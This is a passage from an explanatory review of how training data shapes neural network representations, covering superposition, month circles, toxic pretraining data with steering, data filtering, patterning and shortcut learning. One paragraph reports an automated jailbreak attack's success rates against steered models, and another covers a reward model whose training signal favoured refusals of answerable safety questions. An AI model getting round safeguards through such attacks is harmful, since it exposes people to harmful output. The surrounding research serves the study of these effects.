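The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. A slightly negative bias bᵢ removes small amounts of positive interference, and the ReLU removes negative interference whenever feature i is inactive.

When features were always active, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions, keeping those that counted most in the loss. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in other arrangements. For instance, five equally rare features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon.

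Elhage and colleagues then changed how often one of the five features was active. The other four moved away from it when it became more frequent and closer to it when it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon changed into two opposite pairs, and the network no longer stored the rare feature. Making a property rarer in the training data can thus first increase its overlap with other features and then remove it from the network.

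A neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has room for every feature. Shi, Li and colleagues describe experiments in which this happened. Random starting weights had put two features on the same neuron, and a penalty or noise that favoured sparse activity kept them there.

### When interference helps

Features in real text are correlated as well as rare. Elhage and colleagues tested artificial features that always switched on together and found that their arrangement depended on how much room the network had. With enough room, the network stored them at right angles, so they did not interfere. With less room, it placed them close together, and with even less, it merged them into a single direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional case.

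Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each example was a bag of words, a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that recorded which words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs but not their order. They trained autoencoders with Elhage and colleagues' design on 1,621,198 such examples. Because every feature is a known word, a researcher can look up its direction instead of estimating it.

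In these networks, interference often improved the output. When "December" and "Christmas" appear in the same passage, the overlap between their directions pushes the output for "Christmas" closer to the correct value of 1. For words associated with the Beatles, the autoencoder explained more than half the variance on new text, but it recovered almost nothing when one of these words was the only word in the input. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles". When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the output for "Beatles" low.

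Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, favours this solution. Suppose two features always have the same value f. If both have a weight of 1/√2 in a single shared dimension, the output for each is

½f + ½f = f

where one half comes from the feature itself and the other half is interference. The squared weights add up to 1. Giving each feature its own dimension requires squared weights that add up to 2. More generally, if d features vary along only m independent directions, a network can reconstruct them with squared weights that add up to m, whereas a network that stores each feature separately and filters out the interference needs about d. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, that is a large difference. Real text only approximately follows so few directions, so the networks still need the ReLU to remove the interference that doesn't help.

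As a result, words on similar subjects had similar directions. At 200 dimensions they formed clear clusters, such as sports terms and proper names, and the science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay brought them back. Prieto and colleagues saw the whole progression in a small artificial dataset with twelve features whose correlations ran in a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. The correlations were the same throughout, so whether they appear in the network's geometry depends on how many dimensions the network has.

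Frequency also affects how features share space. As the autoencoders for real text grew, the names of the months became nearly orthogonal, while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, and recovering another 4,073 words required the ReLU.

### Why the months form a circle

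The months form a circle in these autoencoders, as they do in large language models. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and this pattern is enough to produce the circle.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the result for word embeddings, which are simpler models that learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur together. Number the months from 1 to 12, and suppose that the strength of the association between two months depends only on the number of months k between them. Call it C(k). Then

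Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12),  λ = Σₖ C(k) cos(2πk/12)

Multiplying the table of associations by a cosine wave that rises and falls once a year gives the same wave scaled by λ, and the same holds for the sine. Patterns with a larger λ account for more of the associations, so a model with limited space keeps those first. Because nearby months are more strongly associated than distant ones, the slowest waves have the largest λ. Month i therefore ends up at the point (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)), which lies on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions.

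When Karkada and colleagues removed every association between months from statistics on 25,000 words of Wikipedia's vocabulary, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) The information came from other seasonal words, such as "ski", which appears more often with December than with August, and "beach", which does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but number words were not.

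In the what-where networks, by contrast, deleting a few corner combinations soon led individual neurons to respond to both object and position. Those were the only variables, and nothing else in the picture could replace the missing combinations. In text, many words depend on the same underlying variable, so filtering out the most obvious combinations may leave the geometry almost unchanged.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) prove in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* that symmetries in how words occur together, of which months are a special case, determine the shape of the words' embeddings. They use this result to explain why language models represent objects in the night sky on a sphere.

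### Whether separate networks arrive at the same arrangement

If correlations determine the geometry, networks trained on the same strongly correlated data should end up with similar arrangements even when they start from different random weights. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with networks that received evidence for several classes and had to output the class with the most evidence. The evidence passed through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

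The inputs were uncorrelated, correlated in pairs, or correlated globally. In the global condition, the classes formed a ring, like the months of the year, and neighbouring classes tended to be active together. For each condition, Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks from different starting weights and compared all 45 pairs of networks. They calculated the cosine similarity between every two class directions within each network, then correlated the two networks' sets of similarities.

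| Inputs | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Correlated globally | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The measure compares networks class by class, not by overall shape. Two networks could both arrange six classes in a regular hexagon and still get a low score because the classes are in a different order. Low scores for uncorrelated inputs can therefore occur even when the shapes are very similar.

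Suppose an interpretability researcher finds that the directions for two features overlap. If strong correlations in the data produced the overlap, it should recur in a second training run. If the features are unrelated and merely ended up next to each other, a second run may pair them with different neighbours. Small input changes that fool a network depend on which directions overlap, so they showed the same pattern. Changes that fooled one network also fooled a second 98% of the time with global correlations, but only 5% of the time with uncorrelated inputs.

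Image classifiers trained from scratch also arrived at similar arrangements from different starting weights. But when Stevinson and colleagues took a model pretrained on millions of other images and fine-tuned it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the class directions were about equally far apart and their order changed from run to run. This model made almost no errors. They attribute the difference to the arrangement reflecting which classes are hard for the network to separate at that layer, since the better model no longer confused any. The geometry can therefore depend on how capable the model is as well as on the dataset.

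All of these comparisons vary the starting weights and keep the training data the same, so they give no reason to expect an arrangement to survive a change in the data. If anything, they suggest it would not, because an arrangement that depends on correlations should change when the correlations do.

### A cluster is not yet a module

A semantic cluster is a group of features with similar meanings and similar directions, but only a removal test can identify a module. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, two features often pointed in opposite directions along a dimension of their own, at right angles to all the other features. Deleting that dimension would erase both features and leave the others intact, so the pair counts as a module even if the two features are unrelated. Neither feature can be deleted this way without the other, because both lie on the same line. Superposition therefore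 makes it impossible to isolate every feature by deleting directions, but groups of features can still have separate subspaces.

The words in a semantic cluster, by contrast, may share directions with many words outside it, and deleting those directions could damage the outside words too. Prieto and colleagues did not test this on their clusters. They found that words the autoencoder reconstructed poorly still formed clusters by meaning. A word's representation can therefore be close to those of related words even when the network has kept little information about that particular word.

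A network that learns to add numbers modulo 113 arranges the numbers in circles, although no two numbers are correlated in its training data. The circles give it the sines and cosines it needs to calculate the answer. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions in the number embeddings left accuracy at 94%, and removing only those directions reduced it to 3%. The network clearly depends on these directions, but it performs just one task, so the experiment can't show whether other functions would survive their removal.

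A model may not use a circle that comes from correlations in its computations. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, the number for August, and converts the resulting 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving halfway round. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers, so the mechanism is a better example of feature reuse than the circle.

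The model may not even use the points between the named values. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the circle of weekdays in the same model because earlier work had suggested that positions between two days might represent the time of day. They shifted the activation for a weekday along the circle towards the next or previous day and had the model predict an hour. The prediction hardly changed, but it moved by one to two hours when they made a shift of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times.

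### What toy autoencoders leave out

Unlike an autoencoder, which only has to reproduce its input, a language model also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored, and this can require more space. Shi, Li and colleagues review proofs that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs far more dimensions to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. The calculation for two features in one dimension covers only storage, so it may overstate how much features can share space in a network that also computes with them.

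The features are also simpler than those in a language model. Prieto and colleagues treat each word as one feature, either present or absent, so their data omits word order and doesn't distinguish two meanings of the same word. Their main networks have a single compressed layer and use the same weights to store features and to read them back. They partly addressed this by training a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, to list the words it had seen so far in a passage. This network also grouped words by meaning and arranged the months in a circle. But its task was still to remember which words occurred, and training to predict the next word might produce a different arrangement.

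Elhage and colleagues were cautious for similar reasons and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They suspected that the neat geometric shapes were partly specific to their model. The trade-off between the benefit of storing a feature and the cost of interference is more likely to appear in real networks than any particular shape, because it requires only limited space and features that are not always active.

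Real networks also have many layers, and interference affects the connections between them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes this interference as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works across all inputs, not just on a single example. When features overlap, a weight that links two of them may be a by-product of limited space, so the link doesn't establish that the network uses one feature to compute the other.

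## Experiments that change a language model's training mixture

In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, as a feature became rarer, it first overlapped more with other features and then disappeared. Language models might represent rare properties of text the same way. The direct test is to train the same model on different mixtures of text and compare the internal structure that results. This takes a lot of computation because each mixture needs its own pretraining run, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

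In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with toxic text, which developers often filter out before pretraining. They suspected that a model that has rarely seen toxic text represents toxicity poorly, and that this makes its remaining toxicity harder to remove.

### Entanglement in a toy transformer

To measure how much a feature shares its direction with others, Li and colleagues defined its entanglement as

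Eᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one. This is the absolute cosine similarity between the feature and its closest neighbour. It is 0 if the feature lies at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The absolute value matters because moving activations along one feature's direction also changes a feature that points the opposite way.

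When N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M, the highest entanglement among them cannot fall below

√( (N − M) / ((N − 1)M) )

The toy transformer had 12 features and activations with 4 dimensions, so its limit is √(8/44), or about 0.43. The twelve directions that lie midway between two axes, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), come close to this limit, each with an entanglement of 0.5.

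The training data came from three repeating patterns over the same four symbols. Each pattern produced four distinct sequences, each counted as a feature. Li and colleagues varied how much rarer one pattern was than the other two, and trained the transformer ten times on each dataset. When the pattern was very rare, its sequences were more entangled than the rest. As the pattern became more common, their entanglement fell towards the other sequences' average of about 0.8.

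The effect of frequency here is consistent with the earlier toy networks. But 0.8 is far above 0.5, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain all of the overlap. Even the common features ended up much closer together than they had to be.

### Adding 4chan to clean web text

For the test on real text, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

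They then looked for toxicity in the activations of the model's 384 attention heads. For each head, they trained a probe on statements about demographic groups that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, and tested it on statements it hadn't seen. They compared only the models trained with 0% and 25% 4chan data, the two extremes. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the 25% model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More important for what followed, this model had more heads with unusually high accuracy.

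Li and colleagues also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic for the model trained on clean text, and about 11 for the other model.

Toxicity became somewhat easier for a probe to detect, but these results do not establish that it became less entangled with other features. Li and colleagues calculated entanglement only in the toy transformer. A probe can become more accurate because a feature is stronger or more consistent, even if the feature's direction overlaps with those of neighbouring features as much as before.

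The total amount of training text also grew, from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion, because the amount of clean text stayed constant. This is a further problem because more data can produce specialised heads by itself. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found that heads specialised in syntax emerged in the language model BERT as its training set grew. In a simplified model of attention that they could solve exactly, specialisation appeared abruptly at a certain amount of data, and under some conditions the heads learned strong features before weaker ones. Li and colleagues compared models at equal numbers of tokens only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and not with probes.

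With only two models trained per mixture, it is hard to know how much the probe results would vary between training runs. The confidence interval doesn't measure this if it reflects variation among the heads of the two models. 4chan also differs from C4 in slang, subject and format, as well as toxicity. A useful control for these other differences would add the same amount of text from an equally unusual but polite forum.

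### Removing toxicity afterwards

Li and colleagues next tried to suppress toxicity in the trained models with inference-time intervention, a form of steering. As the model writes, the method shifts the activations of selected heads along a direction that the probes linked to toxicity. They steered 30 heads at three strengths and had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. They used the loss on ordinary web text to measure how much the steering harmed the model's general ability to predict text.

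| Pretraining text | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

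Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With equally weak steering applied to both, it was much less toxic, and its loss was nearly as low. This resembles a removal test, since the steering suppresses one function and the loss measures the damage to others. By that standard, toxicity was easier to separate from the rest of the model after training on 4chan.

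The advantage is less clear with heavier steering. On Real Toxicity Prompts, medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave almost the same toxicity at almost the same loss. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. If toxicity overlapped less with other features in the 4chan model, one would expect its loss to rise less. The comparison isn't exact, because the same setting may move activations further in one model than in the other, but it is another reason not to equate easier steering with lower entanglement.

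Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan data made up 10% of the training mixture and rose again at higher percentages, whereas entanglement in the toy transformer kept falling as the rare pattern became more common.

Other methods of removing toxicity gave mixed results. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought the ToxiGen score to 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the 10% model. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the scores were close, at 39.3 and 37.6. With only a prompt telling the models to avoid toxic content, they were 32.1 and 29.1. Another test used an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model with strong steering and 38.5% against the 4chan model with strong steering, a difference of only 15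 requests.

General ability barely changed. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20% 4chan data, then fell to 31.4% with 25%.

### The case for filtering

Li and colleagues' results count against removing toxic text from pretraining data, but the case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without biology text that could help someone build a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, and one version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of the text for a final, shorter stage. All the models trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens, whereas Li and colleagues' models trained on different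 amounts.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the relevant science. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining.

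The contrast was even sharper with ordinary text, since fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining but did not teach the filtered models the knowledge filtered from their training data. This is probably because the later safeguards only blocked access to knowledge that was still in the weights, while the filtered models had never acquired it. O'Brien and colleagues didn't look inside the models to confirm this, and they note that researchers know little about how this kind of ignorance appears in a network.

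The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer, so whatever parts they use to read and apply a scientific text had developed without the filtered documents.

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile their findings with those of Li and colleagues by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning it. Toxicity is a propensity, which requires no precise knowledge, and a model may pick it up even from filtered text. If so, filtering wouldn't remove toxicity but could leave the model with a poor representation of it. This explanation is plausible, and the clean Olmo model still produced toxic text. But nobody has tested the distinction by filtering both kinds of material from one model's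 training data and comparing the model's internal features.

The case for including toxic text also depends on someone suppressing the toxicity later. Without steering, further training or a prompt against toxic content, the 10% 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one. If a developer publishes such a model's weights, anyone can run it without these measures.

A compromise is to keep harmful text but rewrite it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful text to keep the useful information and explain why the harmful parts were harmful, and they turned the worst examples into refusals. In some versions, they also scattered a tag through unsafe passages. Some models saw only safe text throughout training, while others saw only safe text for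 the first 0%, 20% or 60% before the researchers added the rewritten text.

Before any later safety training, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling, which supports Li and colleagues. The safest were those whose training added the rewritten text after 20% or 60% of the run. But probes separated safe from unsafe text best in the models trained on the rewritten text from the beginning, especially when it carried tags. A model can therefore represent harmfulness more clearly without behaving more safely. The clearer representation did help with a search method that discards continuations likely to lead to the unsafe tag, and this method worked best when the rewritten text was included from the beginning.

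An earlier start also meant more rewritten text in total. Sam and colleagues argue that timing itself matters because more of this text did not consistently make models safer. That argument doesn't apply to the probe results, which improved steadily with an earlier start and could depend on the amount alone. The tags also make the probe results harder to interpret, because a model that has to predict them is in effect training to detect unsafe text.

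*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changing the pretraining mixture changed how often models behaved in misaligned ways, and that these differences in behavior persisted through later training. They also persisted after fine-tuning on a further 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions. The paper tested behavior, so it doesn't show what the mixtures changed inside the models.

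### How often a fact has to appear

Whether a developer adds text or removes it, the outcome depends on how much a model needs to see before it forms a usable representation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated this for facts such as which instrument a musician plays. A model might handle such a relation with a single linear map,

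o ≈ Ws + b

where s is its activation for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is the activation from which it produces the object, "trumpet". The same W and b have to work for every musician.

To test a map, Merullo and colleagues used it to calculate how to edit an activation so that the model's answer would change, for example so that it would answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of edits that succeed is the map's causality score. They calculated this score for 24 relations in three models, and repeated the test at eight points during training for two of the models. They also counted how often each subject appeared near its object in the training text.

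The counts and scores had a correlation of 0.82. On average, scores passed 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held whether a relation reached that count early or late in training, so training time is less likely to explain the pattern.

A model can recall facts for which it has no such linear map, so looking only for linear maps can underestimate what it has learned. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

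Merullo and colleagues counted how often facts appeared in existing training sets but did not change those frequencies. Common relations may also be simpler. Each country has one largest city, for example, and the names of both appear in many contexts. A stronger test would be to add enough text about a rare relation to pass the threshold and change nothing else. Li and colleagues came closer to this, but they studied toxicity, which isn't a relation between pairs of words.

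Merullo and colleagues could also use the quality of the linear maps in one model to estimate how often a name had appeared in another model's training data. Their estimates for GPT-J were within a factor of ten for 65% of names, compared with 42% when they used the probabilities of the model's answers instead.

### Specialisation by subject during training

A training mixture also determines how much text from each domain, such as code or medicine, a model is trained on. The ideal experiment would train the same model on several mixtures of domains and measure how much its neurons specialise on each. The closest evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, whose layers are divided into blocks of neurons called experts, only a few of which are active for each token.

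*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts models at different points in pretraining. At each point, it identifies the 6.25% of neurons that matter most for a sample of text and measures how much these sets overlap. In a model called OLMoE, the degree of specialisation was stable, with overlap 48 to 50 percentage points higher between sets from the same domain than between sets from different domains at every point. However, many of the specialised neurons changed during pretraining, and the correlation between the neurons' importance rankings at the first and last points was only 0.34.

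In another model, OpenMoE, the share of domain-exclusive neurons that lay in a few experts also rose, from 49% to 63%, as training went from 200 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. These comparisons follow models through training without varying the mixture, so they can't show how much of the specialisation comes from the proportions of the domains. They also show that which neurons are exclusive to a domain can change from one checkpoint to the next, so an experiment on mixtures would have to measure specialisation over whole sets of neurons.

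### Working backwards from structure to data

In the studies so far, researchers choose a dataset and then examine the model. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead choose a change in the model's internal structure and calculate which change in the training data should produce it.

The calculation starts with a number that describes part of the network. For an attention head, Wang and Murfet hold all the other weights fixed and vary the head's own weights randomly near their trained values, favoring weights that fit the training data well. They record how much the loss rises (φ) and take the average (μ). A low μ means that training has left the head's weights a lot of freedom to change without raising the loss much, at least within the region the process explores.

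The next quantity is the susceptibility, the amount by which μ changes when one training example becomes slightly more common. Retraining the network for each example would take far too long, but a result from statistical physics makes this unnecessary. Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility to example x is

χₓ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L)

where ℓₓ is the loss on that example and L is the average loss on all the data. Both losses vary as the weights wander. Suppose that φ tends to be high whenever the loss on x is unusually high. Making x more common would then make those weights less likely, so μ would fall.

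Putting the susceptibilities for several heads and many examples into a matrix χ gives, for small changes,

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in the data and dμ the resulting changes in structure. To find data that produces a desired change, Wang and Murfet invert the equation:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Many different changes in the data could have the same effect, and the pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. For example, suppose one more unit of text A raises a head's μ by 3, and one more unit of text B raises it by 1. To raise μ by 1, the method adds 0.3 units of A and 0.1 units of B.

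### Speeding up and blocking a circuit

Wang and Murfet tested the method on a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. Models of this kind learn an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" appeared earlier and "the" appears again, a head in the second layer finds what followed the earlier "the" and predicts "cat". That head relies on heads in the first layer that track which token came before each token.

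One of the main patterns in the susceptibility matrix linked this circuit to repeated pairs of tokens in the text. According to the equation, giving these tokens more weight in the training loss should therefore strengthen the circuit, and giving them less should weaken it. Wang and Murfet trained four models with each of the weights 0, 1, 2 and 4.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and responded more strongly to repeated text. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Every condition used the same text, and the models still had the repeated pairs as context when predicting other tokens. The conditions differed only in how much the models gained from predicting the repetitions.

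This is direct evidence that the frequency of a pattern in training can determine whether a circuit forms. It isn't strong evidence that the full calculation is needed, because a simple rule could also find repeated pairs. Blocking the circuit also changed the heads' responses to numbers and word endings, which the intervention did not target, and that model had the highest loss on ordinary text.

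Changes to the training text that Wang and Murfet designed by hand also had visible effects. They drew a map that placed tokens close together if the heads responded to them similarly. When they replaced about half of the closing braces with runs of up to 50 braces, a new group of tokens appeared on the map, ordered by how many braces came before each one.

### Choosing between two rules

A harder test is to influence which of two solutions a network learns when both fit the training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet used a bracket task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). Small transformers classified strings of up to 40 brackets by whether they were properly nested, as in "(())". The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested. A network could succeed either by checking the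 nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Testing the network on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

Wang and Murfet's theory concerns the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the data constrains the weights around a solution. As the permitted rise in loss ε shrinks, the volume of weights that stay within it shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A solution with a lower λ therefore leaves more room for the weights to vary. If two solutions fit n examples equally well, Bayesian statistics favors solution A over solution B by odds of roughly

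n^(λ_B − λ_A)

With 200,000 examples, a difference of only 0.5 gives odds of nearly 450 to 1. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so it is a hypothesis that this formula predicts its outcome.

Wang and Murfet therefore aimed to raise λ for one rule by changing the data. They measured the susceptibilities of 30 networks from an earlier experiment to 1,024 training strings, and compared the three networks that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted brackets. Strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))", raised λ most for the nesting rule relative to the counting rule. Strings with the opposite effect included those whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by exactly two and which tended to have too many closing brackets early on. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them leaves both rules perfectly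 accurate on the training data.

They then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. The average accuracy on the excluded strings is close to 0 if the networks count and close to 1 if they check nesting.

| Training data | Average accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

When the training mixture contained more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. In separate measurements, λ rose for networks that checked nesting and hardly changed for those that counted, which confirmed the predicted cause.

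The almost-equal strings moved the result in the intended direction, but they did not raise λ for the counting rule as expected. Instead, λ fell for both rules, and much more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation that assumes small changes. This is a serious limitation, because a method that predicts the right outcome for the wrong reason may predict the wrong outcome elsewhere. The experiment also doesn't show which neurons or heads carry out each rule, because it identifies the rules from the networks' answers, and λ measures how constrained the weights are.

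### Patterning a larger model

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. In the induction experiment, calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much as training the model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, nevertheless applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, the method's first use outside small models and artificial tasks. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to give better ones. Such models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, regardless of content.

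The training data was 74,508 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. Wang and colleagues calculated a weight for each pair that should reduce the preference for style. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test questions where the worse answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer was. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged.

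The one large side effect was that accuracy in the second of these conditions fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. By discouraging a preference for length, the weights had apparently also weakened the training signal that a full answer can be better than a refusal.

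The weights also worked, without being recalculated, for versions of the model with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that they reflect something about the data and not just one network. However, the method targeted the model's losses on groups of test questions, not any measure of its heads or circuits. The experiment shows that patterning can change a larger model's behavior, but it is still unknown whether patterning can select such a model's internal structure.

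### The size of the models

These models are small by current standards. Li and colleagues trained their Olmo models on at most 25.7 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the 2 trillion used to train the final version of OLMo-7B that Merullo and colleagues studied. The Olmo models' MMLU scores were only a few points above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues' models, the largest here pretrained on altered data, have 6.9 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models now have a trillion or more.

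Model size limits confidence in the results and could also change them. In Merullo and colleagues' comparison, OLMo-7B needed about a quarter as many examples of a relation as OLMo-1B before a linear map appeared. If toxicity follows the same pattern, a much larger model might form a clear representation of it from the small amount of toxic text left after filtering, and adding 4chan text would then help less.

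## When the data lets a shortcut replace the intended feature

In Wang and Murfet's bracket task, counting brackets was a shortcut, a cue or rule that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Like modularity, shortcuts depend on which combinations of variables occur in the data.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many apparently unrelated failures came from networks learning shortcuts. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. A pneumonia detector did poorly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan.

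"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network that was trained to tell stars from moons but learned to rely on their location. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but it could only guess when location no longer predicted shape. More images of the original kind would not have helped, because either location or shape is enough to classify every one of them.

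### Three claims about a shortcut

Saying that a network has learned a shortcut can mean that it represents the shortcut, that it fails to represent the intended feature, or that its decision relies on the shortcut. In the stars and moons example, the network's decision relied on the shortcut, so the network must have represented it, but we don't know whether the network also represented shape.

Suppose a network has to classify birds into two types. Its last layer contains the bird's type b and the background g, each either 1 or −1, and its decision is the sign of b + 2g. The network is wrong whenever b and g disagree, although it represents the bird's type perfectly. Changing the weight on g from 2 to 0 would correct it. A network whose last layer contained only g would give the same answers, but no change to its final weights would correct it.

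Probes can test whether a network represents each feature, but testing whether it relies on the shortcut requires changing the shortcut while keeping the intended feature fixed. Probes can also take shortcuts. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) trained a probe to read the colour of a specific node in a diagram from patches of the image. On some patches, the probe reached 100% accuracy by reporting whatever colour they contained, without identifying the node. To prevent this, the paper added diagrams that lacked the node and trained the probe to answer "not applicable" for them.

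### Predictivity and availability

A network may use a shortcut instead of a more reliable cue that is also present. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain this in terms of a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input).

They generated data from two quantities, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s, which tend to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The predictivity of feature i is the probability that its sign matches the label y, and the network's input x combines the two features along random directions w_s and w_c in 100 dimensions:

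ρᵢ = Pr(y = sign(zᵢ)),  x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

The factors α_s and α_c control availability. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased, while linear networks showed little bias.

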